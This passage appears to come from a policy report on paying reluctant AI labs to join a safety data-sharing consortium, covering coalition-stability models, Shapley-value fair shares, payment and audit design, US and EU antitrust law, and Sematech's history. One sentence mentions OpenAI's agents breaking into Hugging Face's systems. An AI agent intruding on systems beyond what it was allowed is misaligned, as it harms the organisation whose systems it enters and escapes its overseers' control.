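| Effect of the pool on each member's unit cost | Sizes of the ventures that form |
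|---|---|
| Cost is 1 divided by the size of the pool (decreasing returns) | 4, 3 and 1 |
| Saving is proportional to the pool (constant returns) | 6 and 2 |
| Saving is proportional to the square of the pool (increasing returns) | 6 and 2 |
| Saving is proportional to the tenth power of the pool (strongly increasing returns) | 8 |

With decreasing returns, the members of a large venture learn little from a small one but still face stronger competition if they let it in. The number of ventures grows slowly with the number of firms, and three ventures form in an industry of anywhere from 8 to 36 firms. With strongly increasing returns, the last few units of know-how are worth so much that the large venture's members want every firm to join. In another of Yi's examples, where the saving grows exponentially with the pool, a single venture forms however many firms there are.

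The first detection case has decreasing returns, and the second has increasing returns up to the sixth lab. But mildly increasing returns are not enough to keep competitors together. All eight firms end up in one venture only if the saving grows faster than about the 5.2 power of the pool, so doubling the pool must multiply the saving by more than 36. In the two-report example, going from four labs to eight multiplies the chance of detection by only 2.7. The need for confirmation would therefore do little to get a venture to admit more labs if its members mainly wanted to protect a commercial lead. It should matter more for incident records, which probably affect sales much less than the know-how in Yi's model does.

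### What is a fair share?

If what a lab adds depends on when it joins, one way to divide the gains fairly is to give each lab its average marginal contribution over every possible order of joining. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley.

Suppose labs A and B have run similar tests. Each lab's records are worth 30 alone, but because they overlap, the two sets are worth only 36 together. Lab C has technical logs that are worthless alone but help explain the failures. C's logs and either A's or B's records are worth 54 together, and all three sets are worth 66.

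| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 30 | 24 |
| C, A, B | 54 | 12 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 54 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **24** | **24** | **18** |

The three shares add up to 66, so they divide the whole value. But they don't reflect what it costs a lab to disclose its records or what it could get by staying out. If disclosure costs C 25, it won't join for a fair share of 18. A and B could offer it 27 and still keep 39 between them, more than the 36 they would have without C. If C would also get 10 from leaked findings by staying out, it would need 35 to join, and A and B would do better without C.

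A lab's fair share can also be more than its entry is worth to the others. If A joins last and asks for its 24, B and C would keep only 42, less than the 54 they already have. A's entry adds only 12 because B's records duplicate most of what A knows, so B and C should offer A no more than that.

The same problem arises when firms compete for customers. In *Endogenous Coalitions Formations Through Technology Transfers and Fair Prices*, Ferrer, Owen and Valognes (2011) applied a version of the Shapley value to four firms that can license technology to one another. The firms' unit costs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the price equals 10 minus total output. Every firm in a group uses the group's best technology. The paper values each group by assuming that the firms outside it would share technology among themselves.

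| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if nobody shares | 10.24 | 4.84 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Fair share if all four share | 10.32 | 3.73 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Fair share if only the first three share | 11.46 | 5.00 | 2.28 | – |

Firms 2 and 3 would earn more if no firm shared its technology than they would from a fair share of the full group's profits. They would still join if they expected the others to go ahead without them, because a firm left alone against three that share would earn even less. Firms 1, 2 and 3 would all lose by admitting firm 4, which they can drive out of the market by keeping their technology from it.

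Machine-learning researchers use the Shapley value to reward people who supply data for training a model. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) point out in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that the guarantees behind these rewards assume suppliers are already willing to share, so they don't cover a reluctant lab. The Shapley value would also be difficult for a safety consortium to calculate. With six labs, somebody would have to estimate the value of the records held by each of 63 possible groups, including groups that had never pooled anything.

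### When other labs have already disclosed

Other labs' contributions can change how much a lab loses by disclosing its data, as well as how much that data is worth. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, studied an online platform that buys personal data from users who resemble one another. When one user sells her data, the platform also learns something about the others. The others then have less privacy left to protect, so they will accept a lower price for their own data.

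In one example, two users each value their privacy at 1 per unit of information. The platform has to pay 0.50 for one user's data alone. If the correlation between the two users is 0.9, it can buy both users' data for about 0.22 each, which is less in total than the price for one. The same formula applies to larger groups. With six users and a correlation of 0.5 between any two, the lowest price the sixth will accept falls from 0.50 when nobody else sells to 0.28 when the other five do. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.06.

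Labs are in a similar position if their models share weaknesses. Once five labs have reported that an attack works on their models, competitors will suspect that it works on a sixth lab's model too, so that lab reveals little by confirming it. Its duplicate records are worth less to the members, but it also needs less money to share them. The first lab to disclose a new kind of failure reveals more, so it may need the largest payment.

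What a lab will accept also depends on what it expects the others to do. If the platform offers 0.30 to each of two users with a correlation of 0.9, it makes sense for each to sell if they expect the other to sell, and to refuse otherwise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer users towards selling. A consortium could try to do the same with labs by making each lab's commitment conditional on the others'.

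Acemoglu and colleagues show that people who care a great deal about privacy may sell their data cheaply because other people's data has already revealed information about them, so a low price doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless. They also show that society would sometimes be better off without the data market. A safety consortium can similarly harm a lab that refused to join, since members' records may reveal weaknesses in that lab's models. The comparison is limited because the platform in the paper's model makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to users, whereas a large AI lab can bargain, and a lab with rare information can keep its price high.

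The value of a lab's data also depends on who receives the data. In *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023), one buyer's purchase usually makes the same data worth less to another. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) adds that the effect can be positive when buyers cooperate. For example, a difficult hacking test gives a lab less of an advantage once its rivals have it, but a fix for a dangerous jailbreak may become more valuable as it spreads if an accident at one lab would hurt them all.

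### Rewarding labs for what they contribute

Much of the research on data sharing between competitors concerns data for training a model. In federated learning, a common method, organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates to it while keeping their raw data private. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated sets of three and four competing firms with random amounts of data, where the largest firm was the first to propose a sharing group. As in their two-firm model, firms were less willing to share when their products were similar or the learning task was easy, so smaller groups formed.

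The equal-gain contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues designed doesn't depend on how strongly customers respond to quality, so firms can agree on it even if they disagree about the market. But it does require knowing how much each extra data point improves the predictions. To estimate this for hotel bookings, the researchers averaged the accuracy of 20 models at each of 20 dataset sizes. Nobody has a comparable estimate for incident records, which differ far more in value than hotel bookings do.

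A shared pool can also discourage organisations from producing data. In one version of Karimireddy and colleagues' model, a prediction system trained on *m* data points has an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√*m*. Suppose an organisation collects another point only if doing so raises its own system's accuracy by at least 0.001. Working alone, it collects 100 points and reaches an accuracy of 0.75. If ten such organisations pool their data and all receive the resulting system, the pool still contains only 100 points, because whoever added another would gain less than 0.001 in accuracy.

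Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to make the accuracy each organisation receives depend on how much data it supplies. An organisation gets nothing extra for its first 100 points. After that, each further point earns it accuracy worth slightly more than the point costs, until it has access to the full pool. With ten organisations, each now supplies about 261 points, and accuracy rises to 0.91.

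No money changes hands. The public gets a better system, but the organisations end up no better off than if they had worked alone, because the whole gain goes into collecting more data. A lab that faced a fixed legal cost for joining would refuse unless the rule compensated it for that cost, which Karimireddy and colleagues say is possible. The rule also treats every data point as equally valuable.

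They also consider data that are worthless below a minimum amount, such as driving records for a self-driving car that has to pass a safety test. Companies can then succeed by pooling their data when each would give up alone. But no company has a reason to start if nobody else contributes, so they suggest that the organiser commit some data of its own. A safety consortium has the same problem if recognising a flaw takes two reports, since the first lab's records are worth nothing until another lab joins. A founding member or a government testing centre could contribute first.

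*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) adds payments between rivals. In its simulations, ten organisations train a shared model and decide how much artificial data to generate to fill gaps in their own. For each pair, the organisation whose data produce the weaker model pays the other. The payment grows with the difference in performance and with how closely the two compete. The payments sum to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money. Under moderate competition, the payments recovered about 28% to 35% of the benefit lost to competition.

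This is weaker support for subsidised entry than it may seem. Nguyen and colleagues count an organisation as willing to take part if its net benefit is at least zero, even if it would do better by staying out while the others went ahead. Payments in their scheme also go to whoever has the better training data, so a newcomer with worse data would usually pay the members. A small lab that held the only record confirming a rare failure would probably also pay, because a single record hardly changes a model's average performance.

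## How would the payment have to be designed to secure useful records and stay lawful?

In the six-lab example, a lab that joins and sends nothing useful still receives everyone else's records, and a payment for signing gives it no reason to contribute. The members therefore have to make the payment depend on the records the lab sends, and they need a way to tell whether it is withholding any. They also have to satisfy competition authorities, who look closely at any payment between rivals.

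### What the other members can check

Evaluation data are fairly easy to check. If a lab shares a hacking test and reports that its model solves 30% of the tasks, another member can run the test on its own model, and on the first lab's model if that is publicly available. Results for unreleased models are harder to check because only the developer can run those models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already available to the public.

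Members can question the incident records a lab sends, but they can't see which incidents it left out. A short list could come from a safe lab, a secretive one, or one that monitors its models so poorly that it misses most failures.

Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, Hugging Face had its own evidence. But a near miss inside a lab usually has no outside witnesses, and regulators rarely hear of it, so near-miss records are the most useful to a consortium and also the hardest for it to check.

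### How much do venture members choose to share?

*Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah 2000) lets a venture's members choose how much to share, which most models of joint ventures fix in advance. Identical firms form a single venture, whose members jointly decide how much to spend on research and how much of that research to share. All the firms, inside and outside the venture, then compete on quantity (Cournot competition). A fraction *k* of what the members share leaks to the firms outside.

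If sharing itself costs nothing, the members share either everything or nothing. To see why, suppose there are *M* members and *N* outsiders, and each member's research lowers its own unit cost by *x*. Full sharing lowers every member's cost by a further (*M* − 1)*x* and every outsider's by *kMx*. A cut in a firm's own cost raises its output *M* + *N* times as much as an equal cut in one rival's cost lowers it. Sharing therefore benefits the members if

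*k* < (*M* − 1)(*N* + 1) / (*MN*)

In an industry of six firms, a two-member venture shares information only if less than 62.5% of it leaks, while a three-member venture shares if up to about 89% leaks. Ventures with four or more members share however much leaks, because they outnumber the firms that benefit for free.

Atallah also worked out how large the venture would be in an industry of ten firms, if members can turn others away:

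| Share that leaks to outsiders | Firms in the venture | Do members share? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 6 | Everything |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 7 | Everything |
| 0.7 | 8 | Everything |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 | Everything |
| 1 | 2 | Nothing |

When little leaks, members keep other firms out to protect their advantage. As leakage rises, outsiders become strong competitors anyway, so members lose less by admitting them. When everything leaks, outsiders no longer want to join, and the two remaining members stop sharing.

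These results depend on members choosing the level of sharing together and then keeping to it. A firm deciding alone would hold back information, since sharing it lowers its rivals' costs but not its own. Atallah cites a two-firm model by Poyago-Theotoky in which cooperating firms share as much as possible and firms that decide separately share as little as possible. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement sets no quota, so each lab decides how much to share.

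Atallah attributes partial sharing to other obstacles, such as the cost of passing on information or incompatible technologies. If a lab sends only some of its records, the members might therefore get more by making disclosure cheaper than by paying a larger membership bonus.

A study of Swedish industrial firms by Fölster, summarised by Atallah, offers some evidence on what a payment should require. Research subsidies that required firms to cooperate, but let them decide how much to share, did not make cooperation more likely. Subsidies that also required sharing did make it more likely, perhaps because each firm could then count on getting something from its partners, but they weakened the firms' incentive to do research.

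### What research consortia put in their contracts

Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* examines the contracts of 142 ventures registered with the US antitrust authorities. Only about 15% of registered ventures had submitted their contracts, so the sample may not be typical.

Of the 128 consortia in Majewski's main comparison, 56 paid a third party to do most of the research, and almost all of those split the cost equally. For an average consortium, a one-standard-deviation increase in how directly the members competed raised the probability of outsourcing from 47% to nearly 72%. Only 19 of the 128 let scientists or engineers move between firms, and rivals were less willing to allow it. In another group of consortia, a member could license the venture's results to an outsider only if all the others agreed. Majewski interprets many of these terms as attempts to stop know-how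 from leaking.

AI labs could likewise hire an independent evaluator to write new tests and share the bill. No lab could then hold back its contribution, since the tests wouldn't exist until the evaluator delivered them. The labs can't outsource records of past incidents this way, because each lab holds the only full account of its own. But they could have an outside body collect these records, remove commercial details and pass on the rest.

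### Five ways to pay

The form of a payment determines what the lab has to do to earn it.

| Form of payment | What it rewards | How a lab could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Signing | Sign and then share little |
| Fee waiver | Staying a member | Remain a member but do nothing |
| Payment per accepted record | Sending many records | Send trivial reports, or split one incident into several |
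| Access in proportion to contribution | Contributing more | Pad the contribution with duplicates |
| Computing time or evaluation staff | Preparing records and running tests | Use the computing time to train its own models |

A lump sum suits costs that arise once, such as a legal review before joining. A fee waiver can't exceed the fee, but the members can withdraw it after any year in which the lab was inactive. Giving each lab access in proportion to its contribution needs no money, but somebody has to value each contribution, and one method, the Shapley value, is hard to calculate for safety records. Proportional access could also leave a small lab's users exposed to known attacks.

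A consortium that pays per record can easily buy the wrong ones. Suppose a lab has records of 3 serious incidents and 60 trivial ones. Disclosing a serious record costs the lab 20, mostly in legal risk, and is worth 50 to the other members combined. A trivial record costs 1 to write up and is worth 0.5.

| Offer | Records the lab sends | Members pay | Value to members | Lab's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
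| 5 for any record | 60 trivial | 300 | 30 | 240 |
| 21 for any record | 60 trivial, 3 serious | 1,323 | 180 | 1,203 |
| 25 for a serious record, 0 for others | 3 serious | 75 | 150 | 15 |

If the members pay 5 per record, they buy sixty reports of almost no use, and the lab withholds the three serious ones they want. If they pay 21 per record, they get the serious ones but pay more than seven times what the whole set is worth.

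The third offer works only if a reviewer can tell serious records from trivial ones. If the reviewer mistakes more than 4% of trivial records for serious ones, the lab expects to earn over 1 from each trivial record and will send all sixty. The contract also has to pay per incident rather than per document, and the rate shouldn't be much higher than the cost of disclosure, or a lab would have less reason to prevent incidents.

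If the members provide help instead of money, they don't need to count records. Staff who remove customers' details and convert records to a common format are useful to the lab only if it shares. Majewski's evidence suggests that a lab would be reluctant to admit a rival's employees, so the members might do better to pay for staff from an independent testing firm. The lab could more easily divert computing time to other work, unless the members provide it on a system that runs only the agreed tests.

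### Instalments and audits

Members can also hold back both the payment and their own records until an auditor has inspected the lab's files. In the six-lab example, the lab with a sharing cost of 4 needed a payment of at least 1.5, and the other five could afford at most 2.5. If the auditor catches that lab withholding records, the lab gets only the 2.5 it would get from leaks.

By withholding everything, the lab saves 4. It risks losing the payment, along with the extra 2.5 that it would get from the others' records as a member. Sharing honestly is therefore the better choice if

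chance of detection × (2.5 + payment) ≥ 4

With the largest payment the members can afford, the auditor has to catch a dishonest lab at least 80% of the time. This rises to 89% with a payment of 2 and 100% with the minimum payment of 1.5. An auditor might catch dishonesty that often in test results, which other labs can reproduce, but probably not in incident records.

The lab could put down a deposit that it gets back if it passes the audit. With a payment of 2 and a deposit of 3.5, a detection rate of 50% is enough. Atallah cites research by Pérez-Castrillo and Sandonís on the same problem. In their work, ventures may fail to form because firms can't easily contract for the transfer of information, and penalties help. But an honest lab may refuse to risk a deposit if it thinks the auditor could make a mistake.

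Alternatively, the members could spend the 2 on staff who do half the lab's sharing work. The lab would then save only 2 by withholding, and the necessary detection rate would drop from 89% to 80%. Staff who work with the files every day would also notice more gaps than an annual auditor. But they couldn't do much about legal risk, so this option works best for a lab mainly worried about the workload.

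Instalments spread the same incentive over several years. The first could cover the cost of joining, and each later one could depend on an audit. Paying everything at the end would be unfair to the lab, because its rivals might dispute what they owe after reading records it can't take back. An independent body could hold the money until each instalment is due.

The auditor could compare what the lab sent with its internal incident log, take a random sample of test runs, and check the lab's reports to regulators. Staff could report missing records in confidence. The auditor would tell the other members only whether the lab had complied, so the check wouldn't reveal trade secrets. The outside auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026 might be able to do this, although press reports of the plan describe their job as monitoring model safety.

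### When a lab wants to leave

A contract also has to specify how a member can leave and who gets compensated. *Contractually Stable Alliances* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2014) compares exit rules in Bloch's model. Its example has eight firms and sets *A* to 42. The payoffs in the table are in units of 1/9, and a firm's profit is the square of its payoff.

| Sizes of the alliances | Payoff in the larger | Payoff in the smaller | Stable if all partners must consent to an exit? | Stable if leavers can also pay their partners? |
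|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | – | Yes | Yes |
| 7 and 1 | 55 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 and 2 | 56 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 and 3 | 53 | 35 | Yes | No |

When firms are split into alliances of five and three, two of the three would like to join the five, who would welcome them. Their partner would be left alone and its payoff would fall from 35 to 1, so it refuses to let them go. The two would gain 40 between them by moving, enough to cover its loss of 34. If they can compensate it, the alliances become seven and one. Mauleon and colleagues conclude that compensation makes the outcome more efficient, because it makes the least efficient of the stable arrangements unstable and leaves the full alliance stable.

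That conclusion changes if the firms pay each other out of their profits, because the paper's test adds up payoffs, which are square roots of profits. In units of 1/81, the two firms that leave the group of three gain 3,600 in profit and their partner loses 1,224, so that group still breaks up. But the full alliance now breaks up too, because seven of the eight firms would gain 3,675 by continuing without the eighth. The eighth would lose 2,499, so the others could pay it to leave and still gain. They would stop gaining from this only if *A* were at least 84.

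A safety consortium could let a lab pay to leave but forbid members from paying another lab to leave. Requiring a firm to get the consent of only a majority of its partners wouldn't help, because Mauleon and colleagues found that no arrangement is stable under that rule when there are eight or more firms.

Requiring everyone's consent before a lab can leave is also less useful for incident records than the model suggests, since a lab that has to stay can stop sending records. More practical terms would be a notice period, repayment of any instalment the lab hasn't earned, and a continuing duty to keep other labs' records confidential.

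### Why a payment between rivals looks suspicious

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which Lawfare describes as weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means firms can't defend them by pointing to benefits.

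A payment makes the agreement harder to defend, because the same money that keeps a lab in a data-sharing group could reward it for raising its prices or delaying a model. The stability test used for the six labs was originally a test for cartels. An investigator would be more suspicious if the payment exceeded the cost of supplying the records, but a reluctant lab may need more than that to make up for embarrassment or legal risk.

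There is evidence that some firms have used research ventures to collude. Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, describes several cases. In one, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida, which had taken part in various joint research ventures, pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid over $732 million in fines. Such cases reveal only the collusion that investigators discovered, so Sovinsky looked for an indirect sign of collusion they had missed.

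Her test uses a change in US policy. In 1993 the Department of Justice made amnesty automatic for the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began. The following year it offered similar protection to individuals. Colluding became riskier because any partner might confess, while the research benefits of a joint venture stayed the same. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the change should not have affected how many joined.

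Sovinsky combined data on ventures from 1986 to 2001 with the accounts of publicly traded companies. After the change, the average probability of joining a venture fell by:

- 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, with estimates from 21% to 90% depending on how she defined the market
- 34% among telecommunications firms (20% to 94%)
- 33% among petroleum refiners (24% to 54%)

The new policy had no statistically significant effect on research spending or patents, which supports her assumption that it didn't change the research motive. Congress also gave joint ventures more legal protection in 1993, which should have encouraged firms to join.

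Other events could still explain part of the drop. Sovinsky mentions the dot-com boom, the first smartphones and the reorganisation of telecommunications companies. She did not observe prices, and describes her results only as consistent with collusion. Joining was also rare to begin with, at around 1% of computer manufacturers in a given year.

A safety consortium can reply that its data reveal little about prices or output. This is a good defence for sharing jailbreaks or descriptions of broken safeguards, which would not help a lab decide what to charge. It is weaker for sharing tests of unreleased models, because labs also compete on capabilities and release dates, and the results could reveal both to a rival.

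A research venture also raises concern because it gives rivals an occasion to talk about things other than the data. An independent body that collects and distributes the records would reduce that contact. The Frontier Model Forum says its own exchange is confidential and designed to comply with antitrust law.

### What US law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects research ventures whose members notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of their identities and the venture's purpose. As Sovinsky explains, courts must then apply the rule of reason to the venture. Members who lose a case owe actual damages plus legal costs, instead of triple damages. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting and exchanging research information, which should cover much evaluation data.

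The protection applies only to activities described in the notice. The Act also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need. A consortium that paid a lab to join would have to file again to add the new member, and would be wise to describe the payment in that filing.

The Act does little for informal cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that registration suits formal contracts, not engineers who need to warn a rival quickly, and that an advance opinion from the agencies often takes months. These limits matter less for a paid membership, because the labs would negotiate a written contract over months anyway.

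### The missing guidance and the 2026 bill

Until recently, firms could also consult the two agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the guidelines presumed a collaboration lawful if its participants together held no more than 20% of the market. According to Sovinsky, the agencies also rarely challenged a research venture if at least three comparable research efforts existed outside it.

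A consortium of the leading AI labs would probably have failed both tests, and each additional lab makes the second test harder to pass. The members might want the last reluctant lab to join for its records, but a regulator might prefer it to stay independent.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement on 23 February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). The FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for specific guidance on AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). In November, the Chamber's contributors were still debating in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation fits existing law or needs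 clearer guidance.

Congress has a more specific proposal. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which two senators introduced in July, would exempt rivals that exchange information or "assistance" to deal with serious AI security risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over a model. The conditions affect how a consortium could pay a reluctant lab:

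- Assistance includes software, hardware, data, staff and "other resources". Computing time and evaluation staff clearly qualify, but the bill doesn't mention cash.
- The firms must prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for a security purpose. A payment far above the cost of disclosure would make this harder.
- A firm that receives information must have internal controls that limit its use for other purposes.
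- The exemption doesn't permit exchanges of price or cost information. Labs that told one another their disclosure costs in order to agree on a payment might get close to that line, so an independent body should collect the figures.

The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' institute advised the sponsors. The article argues that guidance alone would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent, since Congress passed an exemption in 2015 even though the agencies had issued a reassuring statement the year before. It also quotes testimony that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation, the copying of a model's abilities through its outputs. But a lab that doesn't want to share can also use fear of antitrust law as an excuse, and the article concedes that competitive pressure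 and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has since questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

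Much of this criticism concerns agreements to slow AI development, which the bill would also allow if the firms notified the Department of Justice first. Sharing incident records restricts competition far less. A consortium that pays for records should therefore keep the payment contract separate from any agreement about when to release models.

### European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that outweigh the harm and meet certain other conditions. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. The leading AI labs may well exceed that share, in which case their agreement could still be lawful, but they would have to justify it themselves.

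The regulation also requires that all parties have full access to the final results of the research, so a consortium that rewarded larger contributions with greater access might lose the exemption. If the parties charge one another for access, the price must not be so high that it effectively prevents access. This limits entry fees more than subsidised entry, since a lab paid to join faces no such barrier.

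Sharing records of past incidents may not count as joint research, in which case the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors would treat it as an exchange of information. The guidelines restrict exchanges about future prices and quantities most, and allow more freedom with data that are old or combined so that nobody can identify a single firm. Safety records often have to be recent and specific to be useful, which makes it difficult to rely on that freedom. The guidelines also accept the use of an independent trustee or a "clean team", a small group that sees sensitive data but takes no part in commercial decisions. A lab's security engineers could serve as the clean team and receive a working jailbreak after the trustee had removed launch dates and customers' names from the record.

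## What happened in earlier consortia with unequal members?

Companies in several older industries have pooled research or records with much larger or smaller rivals. In the cases below, the money came from members' dues, the government or whoever used the pooled material. No published account of these cases describes members paying a reluctant rival to join. The closest example is technology that IBM and AT&T gave to an American chip consortium, but it went to companies that were already members.

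### Sematech's dues and the firms outside

Sematech began in August 1987, when American chip companies were losing sales to Japanese competitors. Its 14 founding members included IBM, Intel and Motorola as well as smaller companies such as LSI Logic. It developed better ways of making chips, but its charter barred it from selling any. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe how each member paid 1% of its chip sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured the largest companies:

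| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

In dollars, though, the largest members paid fifteen times as much as the smallest for access to the same results. Whether they subsidised the small members depends on how much each company gained. A better manufacturing method saves more for a company that makes more chips, so share of sales is probably the fairer measure, and the small members paid a larger share.

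Members also had to lend engineers. About 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff came from member companies, and each stayed in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months. Executives at smaller companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best people for a year or more. Smaller companies might also have had little influence over the research. Every member had a vote on the board, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a report for a federal advisory council. But Irwin and Klenow note that the larger companies reputedly had more say.

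The complaints fit the prediction that a small contributor will face an entry fee, although Sematech needed the money anyway to fund its budget of about $200 million a year. Cypress eventually joined, and the Federal Register (2011) lists it among the companies added to the venture.

In 1988, Sematech turned away the American subsidiary of Hitachi, which wanted to join. Only American-owned firms were eligible because the consortium's purpose was to catch up with Japan. No entry fee would have gotten Hitachi in. Sematech later created an international branch, which Samsung and LG did not join. An executive of a related programme told Semiconductor Digest that the two Korean companies were in financial difficulty and had said they would otherwise have taken part. A temporary fee waiver could overcome that sort of reluctance, but a lab worried about lawsuits or its reputation would need a different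 incentive.

### Why members left

Any member could leave Sematech after giving two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three objected to Sematech's shift from testing equipment and improving production methods on its own site to funding projects with equipment makers. By 1991, about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to those projects, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

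Members differed widely in what they thought they had gained. For *Federal Research* (1992), the GAO, Congress's auditor, asked each of the 14 original members about its return on investment. Six said they were at least breaking even overall, and two more had reached that point in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic had expected more, because they wanted cheaper and more reliable production rather than the next generation of equipment. Three companies gave no overall answer, and Micron did not reply.

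Outsiders were also getting more from Sematech by then. At first, an equipment maker that developed a product with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Sematech suspended this rule in late 1991 after strong criticism, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. LSI Logic and Micron announced their departure soon afterwards. The models of stability would predict departures after such a change, but neither company gave the change as its reason, and two departures are weak evidence.

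Larger members could threaten to leave to get what they wanted. Tech Monitor reported that Motorola, which contributed $20 million a year and had 20 staff on site, gave notice that it would withdraw unless Sematech's research moved closer to its own interests. Motorola was asking for influence, which the other members would have to give up even though no money changed hands.

Micron came back in 2007, but only for a programme on cutting manufacturing costs. Its spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) that the programme's goals were "better aligned for our business needs". A reluctant AI lab might likewise agree to exchange jailbreaks but not incident records. Letting it join for jailbreaks alone could be cheaper than paying it to share everything, but the consortium would lack its incident records, which are the hardest to get elsewhere.

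### Who subsidised Sematech?

The federal government was Sematech's largest outside funder. By the end of 1991, the members had contributed $393.0 million and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had contributed $370.3 million, so the federal share was just under half. State and local authorities and the University of Texas also offered benefits worth $68 million to bring Sematech to Austin.

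DARPA told the GAO that federal money had been critical in 1987, when many experts doubted that competing chip companies could cooperate. Sematech's chief executive, Robert Noyce, credited the federal decision with persuading members that the consortium would last. Public money may therefore have encouraged companies to take part as well as covering costs, because a company deciding whether to send its engineers cares a good deal about whether its rivals will still be there in two years.

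In 1992 the GAO asked Sematech's members whether they would pay more if the annual federal contribution fell from $100 million to $80 million. Ten of the 12 remaining members said they would not. Two years later, Sematech announced that it would give up its federal subsidy after the 1997 fiscal year. Companies that hope to keep a subsidy have a reason to understate what they would pay. But the members may also have answered truthfully and changed their minds as the industry recovered. Irwin and Klenow also mention reports of an understanding from the start that the subsidy would end after ten years.

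Sematech's first phase is the best counter-example to the usual direction of payment. Tech Monitor reported that IBM donated the design and technology of a 4-megabit memory chip, and AT&T did the same for a smaller, faster one. Mayer adds that both companies supplied the engineering support needed to start production quickly. In effect, Sematech copied a production line from each. Industry observers expected this to put Sematech six months to a year ahead of the American companies that made chips mainly for sale.

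Two of Sematech's best-equipped members gave valuable know-how to weaker ones. Sharing it probably did them little harm, because both made chips largely for their own products and competed less with the other members than those members did with one another. They also needed American equipment makers to stay in business, which was partly why Sematech existed. In an AI consortium, a cloud company that sells other labs' models might be in a similar position. It would lose customers after an accident with one of those models, but would lose little business if the labs had better safeguards.

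The donated production technology was of limited value because leading American companies already used technology of that generation, and Sematech was aiming at least two generations ahead. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the big members spent far more on their own production methods than Sematech did, and would not commit their best engineers to the consortium. An AI lab could likewise share last year's tests while keeping its newest ones to itself.

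### What Sematech did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations for why companies might join a research consortium. Companies might join to commit one another to research that each would rather leave to its rivals, in which case membership should raise research spending. Or they might join to avoid duplicating research, which should lower spending.

Irwin and Klenow studied 71 American chip companies, including six of Sematech's original members, using 689 annual observations from 1970 to 1993. They compared members with non-members after allowing for each company's age, its usual level of research, its spending the year before and changes across the industry. Membership lowered the ratio of research spending to sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated the reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research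 spending.

That supports the second explanation and weakens the case for a subsidy, since companies can profit from avoiding duplication without one. The estimated saving is net of the members' dues and is three times the annual federal contribution, so if the estimate is right, the members would have come out ahead even if they had paid for everything.

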